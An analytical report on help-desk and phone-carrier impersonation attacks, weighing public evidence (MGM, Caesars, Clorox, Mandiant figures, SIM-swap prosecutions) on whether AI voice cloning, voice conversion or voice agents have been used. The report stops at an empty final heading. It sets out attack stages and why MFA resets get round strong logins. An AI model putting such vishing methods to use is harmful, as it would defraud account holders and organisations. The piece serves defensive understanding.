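# Generative AI and the impersonation of account holders to help desks and phone carriers

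## How phone-based account recovery works and what generative AI can add

Account recovery restores access for someone who has lost a password, a login device or a phone number. Much of it happens on web pages, but some happens over the phone. For example, an employee who cannot log in calls the company's IT support, or a customer with a broken handset calls the phone carrier. A staff member checks who is calling and then makes a change to the account. The term "help desk" can cover all staff able to make these changes, whether in IT support, a carrier's customer service or a bank's contact centre.

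A caller who passes as the account holder gets the same service. Criminals impersonated account holders before generative AI (software that produces text, speech or images) was much use to them. Narayanan and Lee (2022), in *Security policy audits*, recall frequent press reports of stolen phone numbers in 2018. Language models can now hold a fluent conversation, and speech software can imitate a particular person from a short recording. How much this helps someone who calls a help desk depends on what the staff check, and is less obvious than headlines about cloned voices suggest.

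### Why recovery can get round a strong login

When people forget passwords or break phones, a service has to decide whether to help them back into their accounts. It can refuse, and IDPro, an association for people who work on digital identity, gives Reddit as an example. Reddit offers multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code or a registered device. A user who has lost the password, the MFA devices and the backup codes loses the account permanently. A discussion site can accept that outcome, but a hospital can hardly tell a nurse that her work account is gone, and a bank cannot keep a customer's money because the customer lost a phone.

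Under the 2025 digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, anyone who wants to add a new way of logging in must normally first log in with an existing one. That login must be as strong as the new credential, or as strong as the account currently allows, whichever is lower. Recovery is for people who cannot do this. They may present a saved recovery code, receive a new code at an address on file, ask a trusted contact to receive the code, or repeat part of the original identity check. Organisations may also add their own method, such as a conversation with a service agent, if they analyse the risk and document it. After recovery, the person can add new credentials to the account.

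The conversation with the agent therefore replaces the whole login, however strong the login was. A passkey, for example, is very hard to steal by trickery because it is stored on a device or security key and can't be read out or typed into a fake site. But an attacker who persuades a help desk to register a new device doesn't need to steal the passkey. The American Hospital Association warned its members that callers were asking hospital help desks to reset a password and then enrol a new phone, which in its judgement defeated even "phishing-resistant" multi-factor authentication (MFA).

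The checks that replace the login vary widely in strength. NIST calls for at least 64 random bits in a saved recovery code, which gives about 1.8 × 10^19 possibilities. Many help desks instead use knowledge questions, which ask for facts the caller should know. A date of birth within an 80-year span has about 29,000 possible values, and the last four digits of a US social security number have 10,000. Attackers rarely need to guess these facts because they can look them up or buy them.

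NIST also requires that the account holder be notified after every recovery, so that the real holder can object. This works only if the holder sees the message. Goodwin's *Hackers Are Calling* (2026), a law firm's note to financial companies, describes attackers who used hijacked email accounts to reset other passwords and deleted the confirmation messages as they went.

### What the three desks can change

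A company's IT help desk can reset an employee's password and register a new MFA device. Many employers use single sign-on, where one login opens most of the company's applications, so one reset can expose many of them. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025), written for the login provider Okta, describes callers who posed as employees, obtained a password reset and enrolled their own MFA. They mainly wanted access to the payroll system, where they could change the bank details for the employee's salary, but they also entered customer databases and office software. An outside contractor may run the help desk. *Scattered Spider* (FBI and CISA, 2023), an advisory that the two US agencies and their foreign partners updated in July 2025, describes a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks.

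A phone carrier's customer service can move a number to a new SIM, the card or built-in chip that ties a number to a handset. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets the carrier to move the victim's number to a SIM the attacker controls. In port-out fraud, the attacker steals the number by transferring it to another carrier. With an eSIM, a SIM swap doesn't require a physical card, because the phone downloads the subscriber's profile. According to *Security Analysis of the Consumer Remote SIM Provisioning Protocol* (2022), someone who orders a profile under a false identity, or otherwise obtains the victim's activation code, may be able to make and answer calls at the victim's number.

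Banks and online platforms are the remaining group. A bank's contact centre can typically unlock online banking or change the phone number and email address on file. Researchers know little about how well these desks check callers. Narayanan and Lee wrote in 2022 that academics had not studied call-centre authentication, apart from their own work on phone carriers, even though, according to an industry report, call-centre fraud was the leading cause of takeovers of financial accounts.

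Online platforms are better documented, though their help desks mostly answer in writing. For *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), Amft, Krause and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer MFA. The most common advice for users who had lost their second factor, given by 38% of the sites, was to contact support. The researchers then opened accounts on 71 sites and tried to get back in without the second factor. If a site had no automated recovery process, they wrote to its support staff and said they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They regained 37 accounts, and for 26 of those, control of the email address was enough. Four sites let them back in without asking anything. Another 13 required identity documents or similar records, which the researchers declined to send.

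A phone number is perhaps the most far-reaching thing these desks can change, because so many services use it to send one-time codes, which are short codes, often sent by text message, that are valid for a single login. Narayanan and Lee examined more than 140 websites that offered authentication by phone and found 17 where an attacker with the victim's number could take over an account without knowing the password. On such a site, the attacker can reset the password with one text message and confirm the login with another. Four of the 17 later reported that they had fixed the problem. Narayanan and Lee also found 83 sites that recommended text messages as the second factor, or made them the default, over safer options.

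An attacker who controls a victim's phone number can use it to reset the victim's email password, then receive the reset links for other services in that inbox. The inbox may also contain order numbers and statements that another company's support staff will ask about. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) studies this as a "Chain Reaction Attack". Earlier studies had mostly tested accounts one at a time and found some combinations of checks fairly secure. The paper found that accounts with those same checks were very likely to be compromised when the attacker came through a linked account.

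### Calls to the desk and calls from a fake desk

Voice phishing, or vishing, is deceiving someone by phone to obtain access or information. The attacker can call the help desk and pose as the account holder, as the hospital and payroll attackers did, or call an employee or customer and pose as the help desk. The FBI and CISA list these two methods separately. Members of Scattered Spider have posed as IT staff to get passwords and one-time codes from employees, and as employees to get help desks to reset passwords and move MFA to a new device.

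News reports often merge the two, and much of the news in 2026 has been about calls to employees. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked an operation that ran from January to April. Callers posing as IT support approached more than 150 employees at at least ten companies over Microsoft Teams and tried to get them to run remote-control tools or malware. *Vishing* (Alvarez, Jehl and colleagues, 2026) describes calls to employees' personal mobiles in which callers urgently told them to update passkeys or MFA. Some of these calls displayed the real help desk's number.

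The term "help desk impersonation" adds to the confusion because it could refer to attackers who pose as the help desk or to attackers who call it posing as account holders. Paganini (2026), in *IT Help Desk Impersonation Lets Hackers Bypass MFA*, uses it in the first sense. The attempted attacks on hedge funds in August 2026 illustrate the problem. Two Sigma, one of the targets, told Fortune (*Major hedge funds targeted in wave of attempted cyberattacks*, 2026) of an "attempted vishing campaign" that had no apparent impact on its systems. Gurov (2026), in *Thwarting the AI Vishing Attacks That Targeted Point72, Citadel, Two Sigma*, a blog post for a company that sells identity checks, reported that attackers with cloned voices had called help desk agents directly. Goodwin's advice on the campaign against financial firms focuses on calls to employees that claim to come from internal IT. Both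 kinds of call may have taken place, but the claim that attackers used cloned voices on help desks rests on a vendor's blog post.

The right defence depends on whether the attacker calls an employee or the help desk. A passkey protects well against a caller who wants an employee to read out a code, because there is no code to read out, though the caller can still talk the employee into installing software, as in the Teams operation. It does nothing against a caller who gets the desk to register a new device. An attack can also use both kinds of call. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider calls employees to collect the details it needs for a later call to the desk.

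### The stages of an attack

An attacker targeting a help desk first chooses whom to impersonate. Scattered Spider searches business websites to work out who holds which role, according to the FBI and CISA. *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, describes callers who posed as staff in financial roles, whose accounts led to payment systems. A language model can pick out likely names from staff pages, but a person can do the same in an afternoon, so at this stage the model mostly helps attackers cover more targets.

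Next the attacker collects the facts the desk will ask for. The hospital callers had the last four digits of the employee's social security number, the staff number and other personal details, which HC3 thought had probably come from networking sites and earlier data breaches. Software can speed up part of this work. Ropes & Gray's *Don't Take the Bait*, another law firm's briefing, estimates that AI tools can assemble a campaign in minutes, when preparing for each target once took days. This is a judgement about the use of organisation charts, press releases, social media profiles and regulatory filings, and it seems plausible for those sources. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research, lists information collection and target profiling among the steps that language-model agents can automate.

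None of this will produce a staff number that was never public, which the attacker would have to get from a leaked database, an insider or another phone call. The FBI and CISA report that the group first calls to learn which steps a help desk requires for a reset, then calls employees and help desks again to gather the details for one person. A voice agent, software that holds a phone conversation by combining speech recognition, a language model and synthetic speech, could plausibly make the first kind of call, since the attacker loses little if the conversation is clumsy.

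In the decisive call, the hospital attackers claimed that their phone was broken, so they could not log in or receive codes, and that they needed the desk to enrol a new one. They called from a number with a local area code. A language model could help a human caller by suggesting answers during such a call. Voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to produce speech that sounds like them, could supply the account holder's voice. Voice conversion changes a live speaker's voice into another during the call, so a human still does the talking and can improvise. A voice agent could in principle run the whole call alone.

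Live imitation of a chosen person's voice works in practice. NCC Group's *Voice impersonation and deepfake vishing in realtime* describes how the security company built a system that does this. A neural network predicts how the target's voice would produce a given sound, and a component called a vocoder turns the prediction into audio. The company's researchers then used the system in security assessments of real organisations. TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning* reports that they obtained confidential information and persuaded people in important operational roles to act on their behalf.

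The evidence for voice agents is less direct. *LLM agents security duality* cites research in which an agent carried out common fraud steps such as logging in to a bank account and completing a two-factor check. Those steps suit a call to a bank's customer, who can be persuaded to give the agent the code. An agent calling a help desk would need to know the answers to the questions staff ask.

A staff member then performs the reset, so AI has little to do at that stage. The reset depends on how ready that person is to go ahead. An official quoted in NCSC New Zealand's *Attack on the helpdesk* says, "Helpdesks want to be helpful." McWalters (2026) partly blames average handle time, a standard performance measure that rewards short calls, in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, written for Google Cloud. A fluent caller with every answer ready helps staff keep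 calls short.

Once inside, the attacker registers more credentials and installs remote-access tools to keep access. The hospital attackers used employees' email to send new instructions to payment processors and diverted payments to bank accounts they controlled. A language model can help at this stage by searching a mailbox for invoices and writing in the style of the mailbox's owner. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) includes this imitation of style in its model of AI-aided impersonation. Voice impersonation usually plays no part after the break-in, but conference calls are a possible exception. The FBI and CISA report that members of Scattered Spider often join the calls in which a victim's staff discuss how to respond, and an intruder who had to speak on one might benefit from imitating a colleague's voice.

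### When a cloned voice matters

A voice can identify someone only if the listener has something to compare it with. Agents at a large help desk usually don't, because they have never spoken to the employee or customer before and have just a name, a date of birth and some account details on a screen. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* assumes that attackers collect recordings of the person they impersonate, which makes sense for someone posing as a chief executive. A caller to a large help desk doesn't need recordings, because any plausible voice will do.

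The caller's voice does have to fit the account holder's record. TechRadar's *AI voice fraud is exploiting contact centers*, an opinion piece, describes agents who ask themselves whether a caller sounds like, say, a 32-year-old woman from New York. A gang can recruit someone who passes this test, although the article argues that a voice bot can pass it and a human attacker cannot. A young man working alone who wants to pass as a retired woman can use voice conversion, which can change a speaker's apparent sex, age or accent without copying a particular person's voice. Accent may also matter for reasons unrelated to the record. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites work by Ray and colleagues, who found that cues of ethnicity and accent affect how susceptible people are to voice phishing.

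Test calls suggest that help desks can be easy to fool. Stephanie Carruthers, who leads mock attacks for IBM's clients, told Kosinski, in *Scam (increasingly) likely*, that her team had succeeded every time it called a client's help desk posing as an employee to get a password reset. IBM sells such tests, so her remark is also advertising, but HC3's account of the hospital calls supports the same conclusion. Those callers succeeded by giving personal details and claiming that their phone was broken. The alert mentions AI voices only as something that attackers "may" also try.

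Voice cloning adds most when the listener knows the person being impersonated. Senior executives are the obvious case, because IT staff may well recognise them and may not like to keep them waiting. Drawing on Google's own threat research and consulting work, McWalters reports that attackers build clones from keynotes, earnings calls and interviews and use them in calls to help desks, but names no case. Executives are also easy to clone. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) puts the audio needed at less than 30 seconds, and a chief executive may have hours of it online, whereas an accounts clerk may have none.

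In a small organisation, such as a firm of fifteen people, whoever resets the passwords probably knows the voice of everyone who might ask. They would quickly end a call from a stranger claiming to be a colleague. A cloned voice might fool them, although they can still check by asking about something they and the colleague did recently.

Some banks use software to check callers against a voiceprint, a stored mathematical description of a customer's voice. A voice of the right age and sex is not enough, because the software compares the caller with one particular customer. An attacker who has a recording of that customer would naturally use a voice clone.

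The best-known voice and video frauds fit this pattern. Erukude and colleagues tabulate four from 2019 to 2025. A fake chief executive's voice cost a British energy subsidiary $243,000, and a fake director's voice led a bank manager to authorise transfers of $35 million. A video call with a fake finance chief cost a multinational $25 million in Hong Kong, and fake live streams of Elon Musk cost cryptocurrency investors up to $20 million. In each case the victims knew, or knew of, the person being impersonated, and none involved a help desk.

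This is weak evidence that cloned or converted voices are rare at help desks, because the two kinds of fraud are discovered differently. People find out about a fake boss when they next speak to the real one. An agent who has reset a stranger's password never has such a conversation, and if the voice didn't imitate a real person's, nobody will recognise it on the recording either.

Some of the checks that help desks now add could make voice cloning more useful to attackers than it has been. The AHA suggests that organisations contact an employee's supervisor about a reset request. If the supervisor then calls the employee on a known number, the original caller's voice hardly matters. But if the desk puts the caller through to the supervisor, who knows the employee's voice, an attacker may have reason to clone it.

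## What investigations of help-desk intrusions show

The best-documented attacks on help desks date from 2023, and the callers seem to have needed little more than a plausible story. Company filings, court papers and investigators' statistics describe people who talked support staff into resetting logins. Several writers claimed in 2026 that attackers had begun to clone voices for such calls, but none published a recording or named a victim who confirmed it.

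### The casino attacks of 2023

In September 2023 attackers disabled slot machines and room keys at MGM Resorts, the largest casino operator on the Las Vegas Strip. According to Scripps News' *Five defendants charged in connection with 2023 MGM, Caesars cyberattacks*, they used LinkedIn to impersonate an employee and then called the IT help desk. Computer Weekly (2025) reports that the staff reset every MFA factor on "super administrator" accounts at Okta, MGM's login provider. A super administrator can change how everyone else in the company logs in. The attackers later claimed that they had used this access to enter MGM's Microsoft cloud systems. They then used ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, to attack the company's hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual servers on one machine.

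O'Flaherty (2025) writes in *Gone Vishing* that the help desk gave in within ten minutes, but cites no source for the figure. None of these accounts includes what the agent asked before making the change. A LinkedIn profile usually gives a name, an employer and a job title, but no staff number or date of birth. Either the callers had found more information elsewhere or the desk asked for very little.

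In a filing the following month, MGM Resorts estimated that the attack had reduced its "Adjusted Property EBITDAR", a measure of its resorts' earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and rent, by about $100 million. Guests had trouble booking through the website and app, and occupancy in September was 88%, compared with 93% a year earlier. *MGM Resort's devastating computer hacking* (Palmeri, 2023) reports that the company also spent less than $10 million on consultants and lawyers.

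Caesars Entertainment, another casino company, lost data but kept its casinos running. Its *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to US investors, attributes the breach to "a social engineering attack on an outsourced IT support vendor". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access. The filing doesn't mention a phone call, but Computer Weekly reports that both casino attacks began with calls to service-desk staff. A notice to the Maine Attorney General dates the break-in to August 18, 2023, and the first copying of data to about August 23. Caesars confirmed on September 7 that the intruders had its loyalty-programme database, which held driving licence or social security numbers for many members. The notice lists 41,397 affected people in Maine alone.

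According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the Wall Street Journal reported that the attackers demanded $30 million and that Caesars paid about half. Caesars told investors only that it had "taken steps to ensure that the stolen data is deleted", which is consistent with a payment but doesn't confirm one. It had not yet worked out its total costs. It also did not publish what the vendor's staff had asked the caller, so outsiders can't tell which check failed.

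There is no sign of AI in either attack. The callers may not have had much use for it, since a language model would add little to the fluency of a skilled native English speaker. Charles Carmakal, a senior executive at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, described many members of the group as young native English speakers and "incredibly effective social engineers" (Fortune, 2023).

### The Clorox calls

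The calls to Clorox's help desk are much better documented because recordings exist and the company is suing over the calls. Clorox, which makes bleach and other household goods, had paid the contractor Cognizant to run the desk for more than a decade, and sued it in California in July 2025. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the procedure that Clorox says the agents should have followed. From January 2023, they were supposed to send callers to MyID, a tool for verifying identity and resetting passwords. If MyID wasn't working, they had to ask for the name of the caller's manager and the account's username.

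Even the fallback was weak because an attacker can often find a manager's name on LinkedIn and guess a username from the pattern of a company's email addresses. Clorox says the agents skipped it. On August 11, 2023, a caller asked for a new password for an employee's Okta account. The agent asked the caller to connect to the company's virtual private network, an encrypted link that staff use from outside the office. The caller had no password for that either, and the agent reset both. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes the agent's reply from one of three partial transcripts: "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?"

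The caller then said that Microsoft's MFA wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. The desk reset it again in a second call the same day. In a third call, the desk reset the Okta login again and changed the phone number that received the employee's one-time codes, so the attacker could receive the codes directly and had less need to call back. Clorox's procedure also required an email to the employee and the manager after each reset, much like the notice that NIST requires, but Clorox says the agent never sent one.

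Using the first account, the attacker explored the network and chose a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the attacker got the desk to reset that person's Okta and Microsoft MFA, and so gained privileged access to the network. The attacker made at least five calls in all. According to Clorox, any one of them could have failed if the agent had asked for a manager's name and the caller hadn't known it. The repeated requests should also have raised suspicion. When an employee asks for the same second factor to be reset twice in a day, the desk has good reason to call the employee's number on file, even though the request may be genuine.

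Clorox says it noticed the intrusion within three hours. It still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Sales volume fell 6% over the next six months as shipments dropped. The company puts repairs at $49 million and its total damages at $380 million, and has separately reported $100 million in insurance recoveries. It is also seeking punitive damages and a jury trial, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*.

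Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services" and that it had performed them reasonably. It also called Clorox's internal security "inept". That criticism has some merit, since a company can limit how far an intruder gets with one employee's login. But in its public statement, Cognizant didn't deny that agents reset the passwords without checking who was calling.

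In March 2026 a judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The companies' 2013 contract capped damages, with exceptions for gross negligence and for duties about data. The court therefore declined to strike out the $380 million claim at this stage, according to *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Hunton. The judge has not decided whether Cognizant was negligent, and Clorox's version of events remains an allegation, though the recordings can confirm or refute it.

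The lawsuit is unusually good evidence about AI. Clorox's lawyers wrote that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy or sophisticated hacking techniques". They had a reason to stress this, because a simpler trick makes the contractor look more negligent. Cognizant had the opposite incentive, since a convincing imitation of a real employee would have helped to excuse its agents, yet its public reply doesn't raise that possibility. Neither company has reported testing the audio for synthetic speech, but if the agents really asked the caller nothing, a synthetic voice would have made little difference.

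### Marks and Spencer and Co-op

Much less detail is available about the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks and Spencer and Co-op. O'Flaherty attributes both, and one on the department store Harrods, to help-desk scams by Scattered Spider. Andy Green of the security company Avella told her that attackers in recent breaches of UK companies had used false caller IDs or targeted help-desk staff. The attacks on the retailers are further evidence that help desks are a common way in, but her article doesn't describe what the callers asked for, which checks the staff skipped or what the retailers lost.

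Police work supports the link to the earlier attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a site run by a security journalist, reported in July 2025 that British police had arrested Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair in connection with the retail attacks. Sources close to the investigation said that Flowers was the Scattered Spider member who had given anonymous interviews after the casino break-ins. If the sources are right, at least one person was involved in both sets of attacks, and the group did not need new technology to move from Las Vegas casinos to British shops.

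O'Flaherty's article mentions AI only in experts' worries about what comes next. Steve Sandford of the consultancy CyXcel warned that deepfake tools let attackers imitate colleagues during live calls. Green imagined chatbots that would talk to victims until a human took over for the critical step. Neither connected these techniques to the intrusions at Marks and Spencer or Co-op.

### What Mandiant's figures count

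Mandiant's annual report on the break-ins it investigates is the best source on how common such calls are, which individual cases can't show. The report for 2025 draws on more than 500,000 hours of work. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that voice phishing began 11% of intrusions with a known entry point. Only exploits, which attack flaws in software, were more common, at 32%. Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 14% a year earlier according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Mandiant says this is because live conversation is harder for automatic controls to stop. A mail filter can remove a suspicious message before anyone reads it, but companies rarely have anything similar on their phone lines.

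Voice phishing had a higher share of break-ins to cloud services, where it was the most common way in, at 23%, according to Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026). SecurityWeek puts compromised third parties at 17%, stolen credentials at 16%, email phishing at 15% and insiders at 14%. Exploits, which ranked first in the overall figures, were at 6%. The difference makes sense because anyone with a login can get into a cloud service over the internet, and a phone call is a good way to get a login.

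Both percentages cover voice phishing in general, without separating calls to help desks from calls to employees by someone posing as IT support. Mandiant's executive edition describes criminals who impersonate employees to help desks, but its training advice covers ordinary employees as well as help-desk staff. So 11% is the most that calls to help desks could account for in Mandiant's sample, and the real share is presumably lower. A Google Cloud page for state and local governments blurs this distinction by giving the same 11% and then describing the attacks as calls to government help desks for password resets and new devices.

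The figures also depend heavily on a few groups. SecurityWeek reports that ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, and Scattered Spider were behind much of the voice phishing against cloud services. A few arrests, or one successful new gang, could change the percentage considerably. Mandiant counts targeted attacks on organisations that it investigated, so a customer who loses a phone number because someone fooled the carrier would not normally appear in its data.

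Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. In the company's experience, the "vast majority" of successful intrusions still came from "fundamental human and systemic failures". Mandiant did find criminals using AI. It names malware that queries a language model while running, and a program that searches infected machines for AI tools and uses them to look for configuration files. The executive edition adds that attackers use language models to research targets and tailor their deceptions. None of the named examples is a synthetic voice on a phone call.

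Kutscher's judgement is good evidence that AI wasn't what made most of these break-ins possible, but it is weaker evidence about how many callers used some AI. If an attacker used voice conversion to sound like a woman of fifty, and an agent then skipped the identity check, Mandiant could fairly call that a human failure, and its summary would not mention the AI.

### Claims of cloned voices in 2026

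In June 2026 McWalters made the stronger claim that attackers were already using clones of executives' voices in calls to help desks. This needn't contradict Kutscher, who was writing about 2025. Attackers could have taken up cloning in the following months, or used it too rarely to affect Mandiant's overall judgement. McWalters relies partly on Mandiant's consulting "engagements", but his opening story about an executive with a locked account is imagined, and neither Kutscher's post nor the executive edition describes a real attack of this kind.

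The word "engagements" is ambiguous too. Mandiant investigates break-ins, but it also has red teams, which attack consenting clients to test their defences. The executive edition also calls that work "engagements" and reports that it now includes AI techniques, so Mandiant's own red teams could have cloned some of the executives. McWalters may well have seen confidential incident files, and a consultancy has good reasons not to name its clients, but an anonymised description of one incident would have been much more informative than the general claim.

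McWalters also cites the 23% figure for cloud incidents, which covers every kind of voice phishing, most of which requires only a phone. Because the figure appears shortly after the passage on cloned executives, a hurried reader could mistake it for the share of cloud break-ins that involve cloned voices.

Coverage of the August 2026 attempts to break into hedge funds shows how a claim about AI can become more definite as it passes from one article to the next. Bloomberg broke the story, and Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reprinted it. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that attackers had tried to get into Point72, Millennium, Two Sigma, Citadel and several private equity firms. Point72 told investors that it had found no early sign of stolen client data and was still reviewing the incident. Two Sigma was the only one of the four funds to comment publicly, and its statement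 did not mention AI.

Bloomberg explained vishing as the use of technology "to mimic voices" to trick employees, and attributed the whole sentence to its sources. The sources may have known that the attackers imitated particular people, or they may have said "vishing" and left the reporters to explain the term. The second reading seems at least as likely, because the explanation is general and the reporters don't identify anyone whose voice the attackers copied. The definition is also poor, since someone can phish by phone in their own voice.

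The article then quotes Vinod Paul, whose company provides IT and security services to hedge funds, on how hackers "can" listen to a call and imitate the people on it. Paul did not say that hackers had done this to these funds. *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* (Cohen, 2026) relies on Bloomberg's account but opens by stating as fact that hackers had used AI voice cloning. Cohen repeats Paul's remark and adds no recording, investigator or victim to support the stronger claim.

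It is even less certain that the attackers called help desks, since only Gurov's blog post says they did. Bloomberg's sources said the callers wanted employees to reveal information or grant access. Those employees could include help-desk agents, but a reporter who knew that the attackers had targeted IT support would probably have mentioned it. Bloomberg also cites a June warning from Google about a similar wave of attacks on law firms, in which some intruders walked into offices posing as IT workers. If the same people were behind both waves, which nobody has established, they more likely posed as help-desk staff than called the help desk.

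### A prosecution that alleges AI impersonation

AI impersonation is a central allegation in some criminal cases. In November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, who are accused of cheating companies out of more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. According to the indictment, as reported in ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the defendants used AI to mimic a chief executive's voice or image on calls and asked an employee for help with a confidential deal. They then allegedly sent the employee to supposed lawyers at large international firms, whom they also impersonated, and had the employee wire the money.

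ABC News lists losses for six of the victims, totalling about $32 million. The six include two hospital systems, a bank and a mutual fund company, and the largest loss was $11.6 million, at a British financial technology firm. One would expect such organisations to have controls on large payments. The defendants are awaiting extradition, and no court has tested the charges.

This account does not involve a help desk. The employees could send money and may well have known their chief executive's voice, so a clone of it had an obvious use. They had probably never spoken to the lawyers, just as an agent at a large help desk has probably never spoken to the employee a caller claims to be. Yet prosecutors allege that the group used AI for the lawyers' voices too. One possible reason is that a few people had to play many roles, and an employee might have noticed if the chief executive and the lawyer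 sounded alike. A gang that repeatedly calls the same help desk in different employees' names would have the same problem.

US prosecutors charged Jubair, an alleged member of Scattered Spider, in September 2025, when he was 19. KrebsOnSecurity reports that they blame the group for at least $115 million in ransom payments, which is close to the sum in the executive-impersonation case. Its summary describes hacking and extortion and doesn't mention synthetic voices. Prosecutors will include AI in an indictment when they think they can prove it was used, so the omission is some evidence that the group didn't use synthetic voices. The evidence is weak, because prosecutors can prove hacking and extortion without showing how a caller produced his voice.

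### Why AI could go unnoticed

Investigators could easily miss synthetic speech on a help-desk call, because they need a recording to test the voice, and some desks don't record calls or don't keep the recordings for long. Mandiant found that the median intrusion in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, so a desk that keeps recordings for a month would still have the call in a typical case. The median was 122 days in cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers, so in those the recording might be gone.

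Even when a recording exists, investigators often have little reason to examine the voice. They need to know which account the attacker entered, what the attacker took and how to get the attacker out. The login system's records show when an agent reset a password, and they look the same whether the caller was a person or software. The audio mostly helps to establish what the agent asked. Clorox seems to have used it this way, since its complaint is about the agents' conduct. An expert would examine the caller's voice only if one side thought the answer would help its case.

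The way companies report break-ins also obscures whether attackers used AI. Caesars reported a "social engineering attack," which could mean a human caller, a cloned voice or a convincing email. For its percentages, Mandiant sorts intrusions by how the attacker got in, so it would count a call with voice conversion as voice phishing, like any other fraudulent call.

A language model would be even harder to detect than a synthetic voice. An attacker who uses one to research an employee, or who reads its suggested answers aloud during the call, still speaks in a human voice, so no test of the recording would reveal the model. The evidence would be on the attacker's computer or in the model provider's records. Police can examine a suspect's computer after an arrest, so trials of alleged Scattered Spider members may eventually show more about their tools than any investigation of the victims'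 networks.

Companies, security vendors and journalists also have reasons to exaggerate the role of AI. A company that has lost data through a phone call would rather describe a sophisticated attack than an agent who forgot to ask a security question. Vendors can sell products against cloned voices, and journalists know that AI attracts readers. Investigations probably miss some AI use, while headlines report some that never happened, so neither is a good basis for estimating the true number.

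If attackers in the older cases used AI without investigators detecting it, it probably made little difference. The Clorox caller faced no questions, and the people behind the casino attacks were by all accounts good at talking to strangers. But these cases are weak evidence about calls made in late 2026. Speech software has improved a great deal since 2023, and attackers may have a reason to use it against help desks that have since tightened their checks.

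### The incidents graded

The table grades each incident by the public evidence that AI was used in the impersonation itself. "Documented" includes a specific allegation in an indictment, even before trial, because prosecutors will have to prove it. "Asserted" means someone has claimed AI use without publishing evidence. "No sign" means the accounts of the incident don't mention AI, which is weaker than showing that the attackers didn't use it.

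| Incident | Whom the attackers called | What they got | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGM Resorts, 2023 | IT help desk | MFA resets on administrator accounts | No sign |
| Caesars, 2023 | Outsourced IT support vendor | Network access and the loyalty database | No sign |
| Clorox, 2023 | Help desk run by Cognizant | Password and MFA resets for two employees | No sign; recordings exist, but nobody has reported testing the voice |
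| Marks and Spencer and Co-op, 2025 | IT help desks, according to O’Flaherty | Access to company systems | No sign |
| Calls with cloned executives, reported by McWalters, 2026 | Help desks | Not stated | Asserted; no case named |
| Point72, Citadel, Millennium and Two Sigma, 2026 | Employees; only a vendor's blog post specifies help desks | No known theft of client data | Asserted; Two Sigma confirmed only voice phishing |
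| Executive impersonation, 2024–2026 | Employees who could arrange payments | More than $129 million | Documented in an indictment; not yet tried |

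## What prosecutions, complaint figures and carrier audits show about SIM swaps

Mandiant's figures leave out nearly all victims of phone number theft, so court cases, complaint figures and test calls to carriers give a better picture of it. Thieves have bribed a shop worker, forged identity cards and hijacked email accounts, and no synthetic voice or AI-made document appears in reports of these cases. The trend is less clear, because American complaints about SIM swaps have fallen by half since 2022 while British cases have grown more than tenfold since 2023.

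### Insiders and intruders at the carrier

An attacker with help inside a carrier doesn't need to impersonate anyone. On September 8, 2026, a federal judge sentenced Kenneth Carter, a former employee of an AT&T store in Portland, Oregon, to 16 months in prison for selling that help. McNamara (2026), in *Former Oregon AT&T Employee Gets Prison After SIM Swaps Drain Nearly $600,000*, reports that Carter moved customers' phone numbers to a hacker, who used them to get into the customers' bank accounts. Carter and his accomplices received between $1,000 and $2,000 per swap.

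The $600,000 in the headline seems to be the amount the group tried to steal. Court documents list an "intended loss" of at least $593,963 for three victims, but the judge ordered Carter to repay only $99,528, the sum that went from one victim's account to a bank in Portugal. The banks may have stopped or reversed the other transfers. Carter also admitted to swapping other customers' numbers, so there were more than three victims.

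Carter was sentenced recently, but he took part in the crime from May 2018 until November 2019, when agents searched his home and AT&T dismissed him. His case is therefore evidence of how thieves obtained numbers before voice cloning was widely available.

SC Media's *4 arrested in Poland for SIM-swapping and cryptocurrency theft* (2026) reports that Polish police, working with the FBI and another US agency, arrested four people in June 2026. The suspects allegedly broke into the systems of telecom companies' partners and hijacked email accounts, which let them take over victims' phone numbers and then their cryptocurrency exchange accounts. Investigators think the group stole and laundered millions of dollars. The suspects face up to 25 years in prison.

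A telecom "partner" could be a reseller, a shop or a contractor. Many such companies need access to a carrier's systems to sell phones and replace SIM cards on its behalf. The Polish group is, in effect, accused of stealing the kind of access that Carter's customers paid for. An intruder with that access may be able to move a number without talking to anyone, as Carter could.

### Forged identity cards

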